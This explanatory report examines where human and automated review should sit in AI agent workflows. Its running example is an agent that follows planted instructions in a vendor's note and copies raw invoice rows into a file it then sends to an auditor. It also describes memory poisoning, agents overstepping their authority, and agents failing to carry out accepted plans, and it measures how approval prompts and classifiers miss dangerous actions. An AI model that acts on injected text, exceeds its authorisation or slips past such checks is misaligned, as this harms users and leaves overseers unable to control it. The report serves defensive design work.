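# Where to put human review when harm begins early in a workflow and takes effect later

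## What does it mean for harm to begin upstream and take effect downstream?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as searching an inbox, editing a file, paying a bill or sending a message. The usual safeguard is for the software to pause before certain steps and ask a person for permission. Deciding where to pause gets difficult when the step that introduces a risk comes well before the step that does the damage, because a reviewer who sees only one of them may notice nothing wrong.

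*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. A user wants an agent to reconcile the invoices from a company's suppliers, then email the company's outside auditor a report containing "summary totals only". While reconciling them, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Then it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

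Each of the agent's steps is a tool call, a request to run an outside function with particular arguments, such as reading a note, writing rows to a file, or sending a file to an address. The vendor's note is a source, a place where outside data enters the workflow. Sending the file is a consequential action, a step with effects outside the workflow that are hard to undo, since nobody can reliably recall a file from an auditor's inbox. The pause before the send is a gate, where the workflow stops until a person or an automated check lets it continue. The planted text is an indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in material an agent reads and meant to change what the agent does.

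The reviewer at the gate sees nothing wrong with the request. The agent is allowed to use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, the user asked for something to be sent there, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is forbidden because of what the agent put into the file at an earlier step. The harm began upstream, meaning earlier in the chain that leads to the consequential action, and it will take effect downstream.

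### Local and cumulative violations

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local when a reviewer can recognise it from the proposed call and its arguments alone, such as a transfer request that names a prohibited recipient. A violation is cumulative when a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the proposed call to earlier steps, as with report.csv. Highlighting the destination on the approval screen would help a reviewer spot the prohibited recipient but not the invoice rows.

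A violation that starts upstream is not necessarily cumulative, because that depends on where the evidence is. Suppose the vendor's note had told the agent to send the file to the vendor instead, and the user had approved only the auditor. The cause would be just as far upstream, but anyone who read the address line could stop the violation.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks recorded agent runs against rules written in a temporal logic, and it uses a finer classification. Its action-local policies depend only on the current call. Relational policies also use data from earlier in the run, such as where a payee's details came from. Metric policies limit how far back an earlier event still counts, so an approval from last month could be too old. Policies in the remaining class depend on the meaning of free text, which the paper says this kind of monitoring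 cannot settle. The invoice restriction could belong to more than one of these classes. If the agent attaches a file, a record of where the file's contents came from may be enough to show the breach. But if the agent restates the rows in the body of an email, a person or another system has to judge what the text reveals.

Some violations are neither local nor cumulative. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) deals with calls that are well formed and sensible given the whole conversation, yet break a rule that depends on facts missing from it. For example, the auditor's contract may have ended last week, with only the company's contracts database showing the change. The reviewer could not detect this from even a perfect record of the agent's steps and would need to check the organisation's current state.

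### How the risk gets in

A planted note is one way an early step can go wrong, but most of the others don't require an attacker. The table below lists variations on the invoice task. Only the first row is Hossain and colleagues' case.

| How the risk enters | What it could look like in the invoice task | Does it need an adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile content | A vendor's note carries instructions to copy the raw rows | Yes |
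| Honest mistake | The agent misreads an amount and reports a wrong total | No |
| Wrong assumption | The agent supposes that auditors may always see full detail | No |
| Unsuitable data selection | The agent attaches the whole ledger because the totals are in it | No |
| Stored note | The agent's memory holds the line "the auditor wants full rows" | Not necessarily: an attacker may have planted it, or the agent may have saved its own error |

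Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of the hostile route in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, so an attacker can work remotely by placing text where the application is likely to retrieve it. Until then, people had assumed that attackers would type to the model directly. With this method, a vendor with no access to the company's systems could still influence what the agent does with its files.

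It is less clear how common such text is in practice. Google searched an archive of the public web, with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, for known injection patterns. Many of the results were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or notices meant to keep AI crawlers away. Few were attempts to steal data or wipe a machine, and most of those were crude, though the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive excludes most social media and all private email, so the scan is little help in estimating how common poisoned invoices are. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that no one-time fix will solve prompt injection.

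Honest mistakes move down a workflow in much the same way. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a real invoice-tracking workflow in which text-recognition software turns an uploaded document into text and a language model extracts the vendor and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs the output's format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database, and ambiguous cases go to a person. These checks mainly catch output that is malformed, duplicated or inconsistent. They do not fully validate the extracted fields against the original invoice, so a misread figure that looks plausible could pass through undetected.

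*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, describes a multi-agent version in which one agent under strain invents an output and downstream agents accept it as true. It also lists misreading human intent as a common risk when a task is ambiguous.

Even correct behaviour can lead to wrong assumptions. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two runs that end in the same request for a restricted email address. In one run, the agent has already sent a cloud service two email addresses that were cleared for release, and it then sends the restricted one too. In the other, it has answered two questions about room numbers, and it refuses the request. The paper reports that correct precedents also raised the rate of restricted releases more generally.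 The early steps that led to the failure were correct, so a reviewer checking them for errors would have found none.

Data selection goes wrong when an ordinary result makes a further step look natural. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) builds its test cases on this pattern. Each case includes a tool the agent is not authorised to use, and a legitimate tool returns a field that makes calling the forbidden tool seem like the obvious next step. The arguments for that call must also come from the user's instruction or from legitimate results. An agent can therefore exceed its authority using only information it obtained properly.

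When an agent stores notes, harm can take effect long after it begins. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports on a threat model from the security group Forcepoint X-Labs, in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page to its memory as a fact, then retrieves it weeks later and trusts it in an unrelated task.

### Possible, recognisable, irreversible

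What a reviewer can achieve at a given step depends on how far the harm has progressed. Three things must be distinguished because they often happen at different steps.

Harm becomes *possible* once the workflow has everything needed for it to occur. In the invoice case, this happens when the agent reads the vendor's note, because it already has access to the raw rows and a sending tool. Nobody has broken a rule yet. An agent may reach many such points in a day and pass nearly all of them without incident, so asking a person for a decision at each one would take a lot of their time and rarely prevent harm.

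Harm becomes *recognisable* when someone with the right evidence could tell that it is under way. When that happens depends on who is looking and what evidence they have. Copying the rows into report.csv does not obviously break the user's instruction, which limited what the auditor may receive and did not mention what the agent may write to a file. An observer with the full record might get suspicious then, but could be confident only when the agent proposes the send, because that step would give the auditor the raw rows despite the restriction. A reviewer who sees only the request could not recognise the harm even then, unless the request came with some provenance, a record of the sources and steps behind the file.

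Finding the step where things went wrong is a task in its own right. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent runs in which nobody attacks the agent, has a model read the full numbered record of a run and name the exact message where the agent violated a constraint. A person at an approval prompt normally gets to read much less than that.

Harm becomes *irreversible* when its effect leaves the workflow and nobody can call it back. Hossain and colleagues build their threat model around this point. Their adversary controls content that the agent encounters but cannot tamper with the user's policy, the event recorder or the gate. The adversary succeeds only if the agent executes the forbidden effect, so unsafe text and refused proposals do not count. By that standard, a gate just before the send is early enough, but the reviewer there lacks evidence.

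The order can vary, though. If the agent had used an outside website to convert the rows into a CSV file, the data would have left the company during a step that looked like formatting, and a review gate on the email would have come too late. With the expired audit contract, the harm might become recognisable only after the file has been sent, when somebody opens the contracts database. A poisoned memory makes harm possible weeks before there is any action to review.

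Official advice on human approval focuses mostly on actions that can't be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In the same guidance, they call for security controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, which is much further upstream than the approvals.

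Existing gates differ in which of the three moments they rely on. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) identifies three common patterns. Some systems ask for approval before each potentially consequential action. Others let the agent act and show a person the result before it commits or continues, which works only while someone can still undo the result. Others run freely until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. This kind of alarm can catch only what the software can recognise at that step, and in the invoice case an alarm that checked the recipient would not have gone off.

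### How many workflows have a human gate

Tang and colleagues studied 6,003 public workflows that use a language model, all from n8n, a platform where people build automations by connecting boxes. n8n stores each workflow as a file that lists its steps and connections. They traced the paths forward from every language-model step, up to six steps, to see whether the output could reach an action on an outside service and what stood in between.

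In 167 workflows (2.78%), there was a human approval step on the path from the model's output to an outside action. In 1,592 (26.52%), the output could reach an outside action without passing through a person or any control logic. In another 2,509 (41.80%), it passed through parsing, branching or validation first, but this category includes steps that only sort messages into folders and don't check whether the action is allowed. The remaining workflows had no such path, or no model step that the analysis could trace. Excluding them raises the share with a human approval step to only about 3.9%.

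The figure could be too high or too low. Tang and colleagues counted a workflow as human-gated if any path had an approval step, even if its other paths had none. But they also required explicit signs of approval and stopped looking after six steps, so they may have missed some gates. A manual check of 200 workflows supported their reading of the paths.

The larger limits come from the material. A workflow file records a design, so it does not show what happens when the workflow runs, whether the approver reads anything before clicking, or whether somebody checks the output outside n8n. Public templates also lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, and companies keep many production workflows private.

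Data from live use look very different. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface for developers, and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. Tang and colleagues counted designs, whereas Anthropic counted individual calls. Nearly half of those calls were in software engineering, where one closely watched coding session can produce many calls. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify them. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. The company also could not reconstruct how single calls combined into longer sequences. A call to send report.csv would count towards the 73% if someone approved it, whether or not they knew what the file contained.

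## What does review at the final action catch, and what does it miss?

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 let users approve or reject individual operations while the agent runs. They rate this kind of approval high in both the security it guarantees and the effort it requires. The security rating depends on whether the reviewer can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

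### The case for a gate at the last step

The raw rows in the invoice task could get into report.csv in several ways, and a reviewer earlier in the workflow would have to watch for each one. But the file reaches the auditor only if the agent calls a tool that sends it. A review gate on that tool therefore covers all of these ways, including any that nobody thought of, as long as no other tool can send the file.

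Automatic checks at the start and end of a workflow can miss harm in the middle. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software kit, explains that an automatic check called an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain. An output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final output. Suppose a company splits the invoice task among three agents. The first takes the user's request, the second reads the vendors' notes and emails the report, and the third tells the user that the job is done. Neither guardrail would run for the second agent, which could read the planted note and email the raw rows.

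OpenAI advises developers who need checks around every tool call in such a workflow to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect". Its human approvals are also attached to tools. When an agent calls a tool that needs approval, the software records an interruption and saves the state of the run instead of running the tool. It resumes from that state once somebody has decided, even if the call came from an agent nested inside another agent. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI also says the system should refuse the action if the review times out.

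Another advantage of waiting until the final action is that the request is specific by then. A plan to "email the auditor the totals" doesn't specify which file the agent will attach or which address it will use, but the final request includes both.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of defences for agents, shows how an attacker can exploit an approval that leaves the details open. In its example, Alice wants an agent to send a reply. In one design, she approves the next use of the sending tool, whatever the content. An injected instruction then triggers a call that sends her private data and uses up the approval, so her own reply is never sent. In the other design, she approves the call's exact arguments, and the injected call succeeds only if the private data is identical to her reply. Even this design leaks some information, because an attacker who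 can watch the individual steps learns whether the two match.

Review at the final action also lets the reviewer use more recent facts. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a rule-checking layer for agents, distinguishes whether an action is permitted from whether the call is well formed. Permission may depend on the state of a database, what the user has been shown, or whether the agent already attempted the same operation. A refund that looked fine in the plan could be a duplicate by the time the agent issues it. If the reviewer refuses, the agent has not yet sent the money or file.

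### When an allowed and a forbidden request look the same

In one run of the invoice task, the agent writes summary totals into report.csv, as the user wanted. In another, it follows the vendor's note and writes the raw rows instead. Both runs end with a request to send report.csv to the auditor, and the approval screen shows the same tool, recipient and file name. The reviewer should approve the first request and refuse the second, but can't tell from the screen which is which.

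If the reviewer approves requests that look like this one with probability *q*, then a share *q* of the forbidden requests gets through and a share 1 − *q* of the legitimate ones gets blocked. The two error rates add up to 1 whatever *q* is, just as they would if the reviewer tossed a coin. A stricter reviewer lets fewer forbidden requests through but blocks more legitimate ones. If one request in a hundred is forbidden, refusing all hundred stops one leak and holds up 99 proper reports, so most organisations would end up approving everything. More training or a second reviewer looking at the same screen wouldn't help.

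In this case, the reviewer could tell the two requests apart by opening the file, since raw invoice rows don't look much like summary totals. But some problems don't show in the file's contents. For example, a total based on a misread invoice would look plausible.

The user study by Hossain and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often reviewers approve violations when they see little context. Volunteers approved or denied an agent's proposals, half of which broke the user's restrictions. One group of 20 people saw only a short description of each action and approved 66 of 120 violating proposals. Another group of 20 saw the exact arguments of each call, but neither the user's restrictions nor the earlier steps. They approved 52 of 120 violating proposals and 108 of 120 legitimate ones.

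The second group did much better than chance, partly because about a third of the violations were local. But if this group had the same mix as the others, it must have refused at least 28 of the 80 cumulative violations, even if it caught all 40 local ones. That is 35%, compared with 10% of legitimate requests, so some of the cumulative violations must have left a clue in the request itself. The invoice example, where nothing on the screen differs, is therefore the extreme case, and many other requests will only be hard to judge. On average, half the proposals the participants saw were violations, which may also have made them warier than someone who sees one a month.

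The gate may still be in the right place. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result roughly as two conditions: the sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether the system has complied, and a compliant run must not have contained a violation at any earlier point. Access rules that depend on history can meet these conditions. "Never send the auditor anything built from raw rows" is one such rule, provided the record shows what each file was built from. A gate on the sending tool could enforce it if whoever decides there has the record.

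In its advice on cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and "only the context needed to evaluate it". For report.csv, that context includes the earlier copying step. A developer who takes context to mean the recipient and the file name would leave that step out.

### When reviewers don't notice what is in front of them

A reviewer can also miss harm that is plainly visible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports an experiment on this. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can run commands on a developer's computer. With manual approval, the user decides whether each command may run. In auto mode, a classifier model decides instead, by sorting tool calls into acceptable and unacceptable.

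Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command.

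Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic describes the commands as "clearly dangerous", so they were local violations, recognisable from the commands alone. The announcement doesn't include the commands, so readers have to rely on the company's description.

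The people caught very little that the classifier missed. They blocked only 6 commands that it allowed, while it blocked 800 that a person approved. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have got through.

These numbers warrant caution. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer guarding a live customer database might read more closely. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in the study, and a reviewer who refuses many commands will catch many harmful ones. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its subscription plans, so it has an interest in manual approval looking bad. Even so, if careful developers did three times as well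 as the 13.6% catch rate in the study, manual approval would still be a weak safeguard.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure is hard to interpret, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all were safe. Anthropic accepts that most probably are safe, but still suspects that users click reflexively, partly because they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point avoided prompts by running the agent with permission checks bypassed or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

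Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was still optional then, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

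Closer attention would not have helped the reviewer in the invoice example catch the problem, and neither would replacing the reviewer with software. A classifier doesn't get tired after 50 prompts, but if it received only the request to send report.csv to the auditor, it too would lack the information to judge that request. How much better it does than a person depends on what information its designers give it.

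### When the information itself is wrong

Several people can approve a harmful action when the display they rely on is false, as happened in the theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. On 21 February 2025, the company was moving a large amount of ether, a digital currency, between two of its own accounts. Chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives all had to approve the transfer, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report. Hackers had already broken into the systems of Safe, the outside company whose software Bybit used for these approvals. Zhou approved what appeared to be a routine transaction, which gave the hackers control of the account.

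Attackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit. Bybit (2025) said that day that the attack had "masked the signing interface". The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

The harm had begun earlier, outside the company. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* calls the attack a supply chain compromise and traces it to a developer at Safe, whom the attackers had deceived earlier that month. Requiring several signatures protects well against one dishonest or careless employee, because the others can refuse. It protects much less when all the signers rely on the same compromised software, because a false display can mislead them all at once.

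In the invoice example, the request to send report.csv was accurate but incomplete, and the reviewer needed to know more about the file. Bybit's signers, however, saw a false description of the transaction they were signing. More detail from the same screen could also have been false, so they needed a source that the attackers did not control.

The signers may have had an independent way to check the transaction. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an expert who says that they approved it without verifying its full details on the separate hardware device that stores the signing keys. On that account, the signers were inattentive as well as misinformed. A closer look might not have helped, though, if the device showed the details in a form that an executive couldn't interpret. The two causes are therefore hard to separate in this case, and final review needs both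 independent evidence and someone who examines it.

### Medication errors, by the step where they began

Hospitals have for decades studied a similar chain, in which a doctor orders a drug, staff transcribe the order, a pharmacy dispenses the drug and a nurse gives it to the patient. For *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (1995), Leape, Bates and colleagues followed every admission to 11 units of two Boston hospitals over six months. They identified 334 errors that had harmed a patient or could have, and recorded the step where each occurred and whether anybody caught it in time.

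Two decades later, *Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events* (Dedefo, Mitike and Angamo, 2016) reported comparable data on 233 children in one Ethiopian hospital ward.

| Step where the error occurred | Caught in time, Leape and colleagues | Caught in time, Dedefo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 63 of 130 (48%) | 20 of 235 (8.5%) |
| Transcription | 13 of 40 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
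| Dispensing | 13 of 38 (34%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Administration | 2 of 126 (2%) | No figure given |

In Boston, nurses caught 55 of the 63 intercepted ordering errors and pharmacists caught the other 8. Across all steps, nurses made 86% of the interceptions. This is good evidence for putting a check near the end of a workflow, where one person can catch mistakes from every earlier step. Nurses could also have information about the patient that the doctor had overlooked. They stopped 10 orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, but gave such drugs to five other patients.

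By contrast, nobody later in the process can catch a mistake in giving the drug. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* makes the same point and adds that nurses often face interruptions while giving drugs, which raises the risk of error.

The gap between 48% and 2% comes partly from how Leape and colleagues counted errors. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, they recorded one error each at ordering, dispensing and administration, because staff at each step could have prevented the overdose. An ordering error that everybody missed could therefore also count as a missed administration error, but one that a nurse stopped could not. Nurses may also have noticed slips before giving the drug and left no record of them.

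In the Ethiopian study, a check near the end did not always catch earlier errors. At administration, staff caught 15 of the 21 dispensing errors but none of the 235 ordering errors. They caught 15 of the ordering errors at transcription and 5 at dispensing. One possible explanation is that a nurse can spot a pharmacy mistake by comparing the drug with the order, but has less to go on when the order itself is wrong. Dedefo and colleagues did not test this, though they found that the most common cause of errors was a lack of knowledge about the medication. The percentages for the two hospitals aren't directly comparable, because the Ethiopian study counted all medication errors, including many that posed little danger, whereas the Boston study counted only those that caused injury or could have.

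An automated check at the last step can reduce errors. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) compared units in an academic medical centre before and after they introduced bar-code verification for giving drugs. Observers watched 14,041 administrations. Excluding doses given early or late, the error rate fell from 11.5% to 6.8%, and the rate of potentially harmful errors fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes on the units may have contributed. A scan checks the drug against the order, so it can't detect that a doctor ordered the wrong drug.

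## Can the harm be caught earlier, in the inputs or in the plan?

Checking the prescription itself might catch the mistakes that a bar-code scan misses. Similarly, a reviewer can look for problems before an agent's final action, in the material the agent reads and in the plan it proposes before starting work.

The best argument for reviewing inputs is that one bad document can affect many later steps. In the invoice task, the planted note led to one file and one email. It could also have led to a payment, a misleading summary for another agent, or an entry in the agent's memory, and a later reviewer would have to catch each of these separately. Removing the note before the agent read it would have prevented all of them.

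### Screening what the agent reads

Claude Code's auto mode checks both inputs and actions, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described in March 2026. The input check is a probe, a detector that scans files, web pages, command output and other tool results before they reach the agent. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and go by what the user asked for.

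The second layer is the classifier that stands in for a human approver and judges an action before it runs. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the project folder. If report.csv were in that folder, the agent could write the raw rows to it unchecked, and the classifier's first check would come when the agent tried to send the file.

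The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tool results and the agent's own commentary. As a result, text in a poisoned document can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's commentary can't lead it to a bad decision. If a file contains an instruction to post secret keys to a web address, the classifier can block the post without seeing the file, because the user never asked for the keys to be posted.

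The drawback is that the classifier has less information about where data came from. In Anthropic's example, it can't determine whether the agent looked up or invented a job number that the user never mentioned. In the invoice task, it would have the user's "summary totals only" restriction and the earlier call that wrote report.csv, so it might well flag the raw rows. It couldn't detect that the agent had misread an amount, because the invoice is a tool result, which the classifier doesn't receive.

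Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases where the agent overstepped its instructions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

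The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

Anthropic published no error rates for the probe, so the value of the input layer is hard to judge. In principle, the layers reinforce each other, because an injection has to get past the probe and then produce an action that looks safe and wanted to a classifier that isn't given the injected text. In a later test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% when the company's latest models ran without permission checks, so the test could show little about what the two layers added.

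Another of Anthropic's checks works only if it happens early. When the main agent hands a task to a helper agent, the helper receives the task as though the user had written it, so everything the helper then does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at the handover, when it is still clear that the main agent chose the task.

### Most alerts come from harmless documents

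Suppose a company screens 10,000 documents, of which 5 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will raise about 105 alerts, of which about 100 will be false. At five minutes per alert, a person would need nearly nine hours to review them all.

More generally, if a share *p* of documents is harmful and the detector flags a share *d* of the harmful ones and *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alerts that are real is

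*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When harmful documents are this rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. A detector that caught every harmful document would raise 5 correct alerts instead of 4.75, alongside the same 100 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alerts, so roughly one alert in three would be correct.

People may also start clicking through alerts after a long run of false ones, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do with permission prompts. A probe that warns the agent avoids this because a false warning doesn't interrupt anybody. But the agent must then decide what to do about text that is meant to influence it.

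Harmful actions are rare too, so checks on actions also produce false alarms. But a workflow may have far fewer actions than inputs. If the 10,000 documents led to only 100 emails, a person could review every email with about as much effort as reviewing the 105 alerts. That review could also catch some mistakes that no attacker caused.

### Data that becomes harmful when the agent uses it

The raw invoice rows contain no hidden instructions, so even a perfect detector of such instructions would not flag them. The rows are genuine, and the agent has to read them to calculate the totals. They cause a breach only if the agent sends them to the auditor, so someone reviewing the inputs would have no good reason to block them.

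*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate, and the email includes sensitive data. The agent may need access to sensitive data for debugging, so a reviewer would have to know about the later email to see the problem.

Attackers can also exploit this. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers and distinguished hidden instructions from what they call malicious data injection, in which the planted material contains no instructions but causes damage when a sensitive operation uses it. Their examples include malicious software packages and false values for financial parameters.

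A vendor's note with a false bank account number would fit this description. The number looks like any other, so a reviewer would have to check it against the company's vendor records, and the check would matter only if the agent was going to pay that account. Approving the document once and trusting it from then on doesn't help much either, because the reviewer can't foresee every way the agent will use it.

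### Judging an output together with its input

If an input is harmful only in combination with a later output, an obvious remedy is to check them together. Anthropic has tested this on chat models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that stop Claude from giving dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, and the second did not have access to the prompt. Its replacement, called an exchange classifier, checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing.

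Testers trying to break the older system found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries. Against the exchange classifier, they found 2 in about 226,000. The rate was less than half as high, but 2 cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the two systems protected different Claude models.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. In the production version, the first stage is a simple calculation on internal activity the model already produces as it writes. It passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

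| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

A refusal rate of 0.05% would greatly improve the results in the earlier example with 10,000 documents. Even if every refusal were a mistake, there would be about 5 false alerts alongside the 4.75 real ones. However, these classifiers detect one narrow subject, and what counts as dangerous in that subject is much the same for every user. Whether invoice rows may go to an auditor, by contrast, depends on what the particular user said.

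The results also seem to conflict with the design of auto mode, whose classifier receives no tool results. Anthropic tried giving that classifier the tool results and the agent's messages, and it got worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's instructions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

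Part of the explanation may be who wrote the extra material. A user's prompt helps show what the model's answer means. A tool result may come from an outsider who wants to mislead the reader, and the agent's commentary may make a bad decision look justified. Facts that the software can look up itself don't have this problem. After the safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more of these facts, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

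### Approving a plan before the agent starts

A person can also step in before the agent has done most of its reading. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way. The user describes a task, and a lead agent asks about anything unclear, then proposes a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for another version, and the agents begin only after the user accepts the plan. If the lead agent later decides the plan has to change, it needs the user's approval again.

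The plan is a good place to catch misunderstandings. In the invoice task, the agent might wrongly assume that auditors are always allowed to see full detail. If its plan included "email the full ledger to the auditor", the user could correct that line before the agent sent anything. The user can also add knowledge the agent lacks. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans to look for a certain charger on Amazon, when the user knows that only Microsoft's website officially sells it.

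But a plan may contain too little detail to show anything else. In three of Mozannar and colleagues' four sets of test tasks, the median plan had two steps. A two-step plan for the invoice task would look the same whether the agent later sent totals or raw rows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument.

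Magentic-UI therefore also has approval steps during the work. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The software requests the user's approval before any action labeled "always", such as uploading a file. For actions labeled "maybe", such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether to request approval.

### What a 39% rejection rate measures

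Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of permission prompts. Users may well examine plans more closely, but the rejection rate doesn't show how often they stop something harmful.

A high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are preventing harm. Suppose two of 100 plans would leak data. One user rejects 39 plans because they are too long or use the wrong software library, but approves both dangerous ones. Another user rejects only the two dangerous plans, preventing both leaks with a much lower rejection rate. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans or how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm.

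A plan may involve a dozen choices, while a permission prompt usually concerns one command, so a user who reviews both with equal care would probably reject more plans than prompts. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes.

Other studies suggest that people use plan review mainly to settle what they want. In one study, the 12 Magentic-UI users often edited plans to add personal preferences. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers who plan with an agent struggle to put their goals into prompts and divide up the task.

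In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) recorded what 16 developers asked for when they reviewed plans. Each developer planned one software feature in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and another in Waypoint, a tool that displays the assumptions behind a plan and lets the reviewer comment on them. In the ordinary mode, developers made 54 requests. The largest category, with 12 requests, was about how the plan was presented. Another 11 were for clarification, 7 were to correct or add a software requirement, and 6 were for tests or evidence. No category was specifically about security.

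With Waypoint, requests for tests or evidence rose to 20 and requests about what the software had to do rose to 15, so the design of the review screen seems to affect what people look for. Review and revision took an average of 18 minutes instead of 8. Developers felt more in control but did no better on a short comprehension quiz.

Felder and colleagues also interviewed 10 software practitioners. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the result later. That makes sense for code in a repository, but not for an email to an auditor, which a user can't undo.

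Agents may also fail to follow an accepted plan. When Felder and colleagues had agents carry out the accepted plans unsupervised, the agents failed to fulfil 7 of the 18 commitments that developers had added in the ordinary mode and 2 of the 33 added with Waypoint.

### Do people notice when a plan is wrong?

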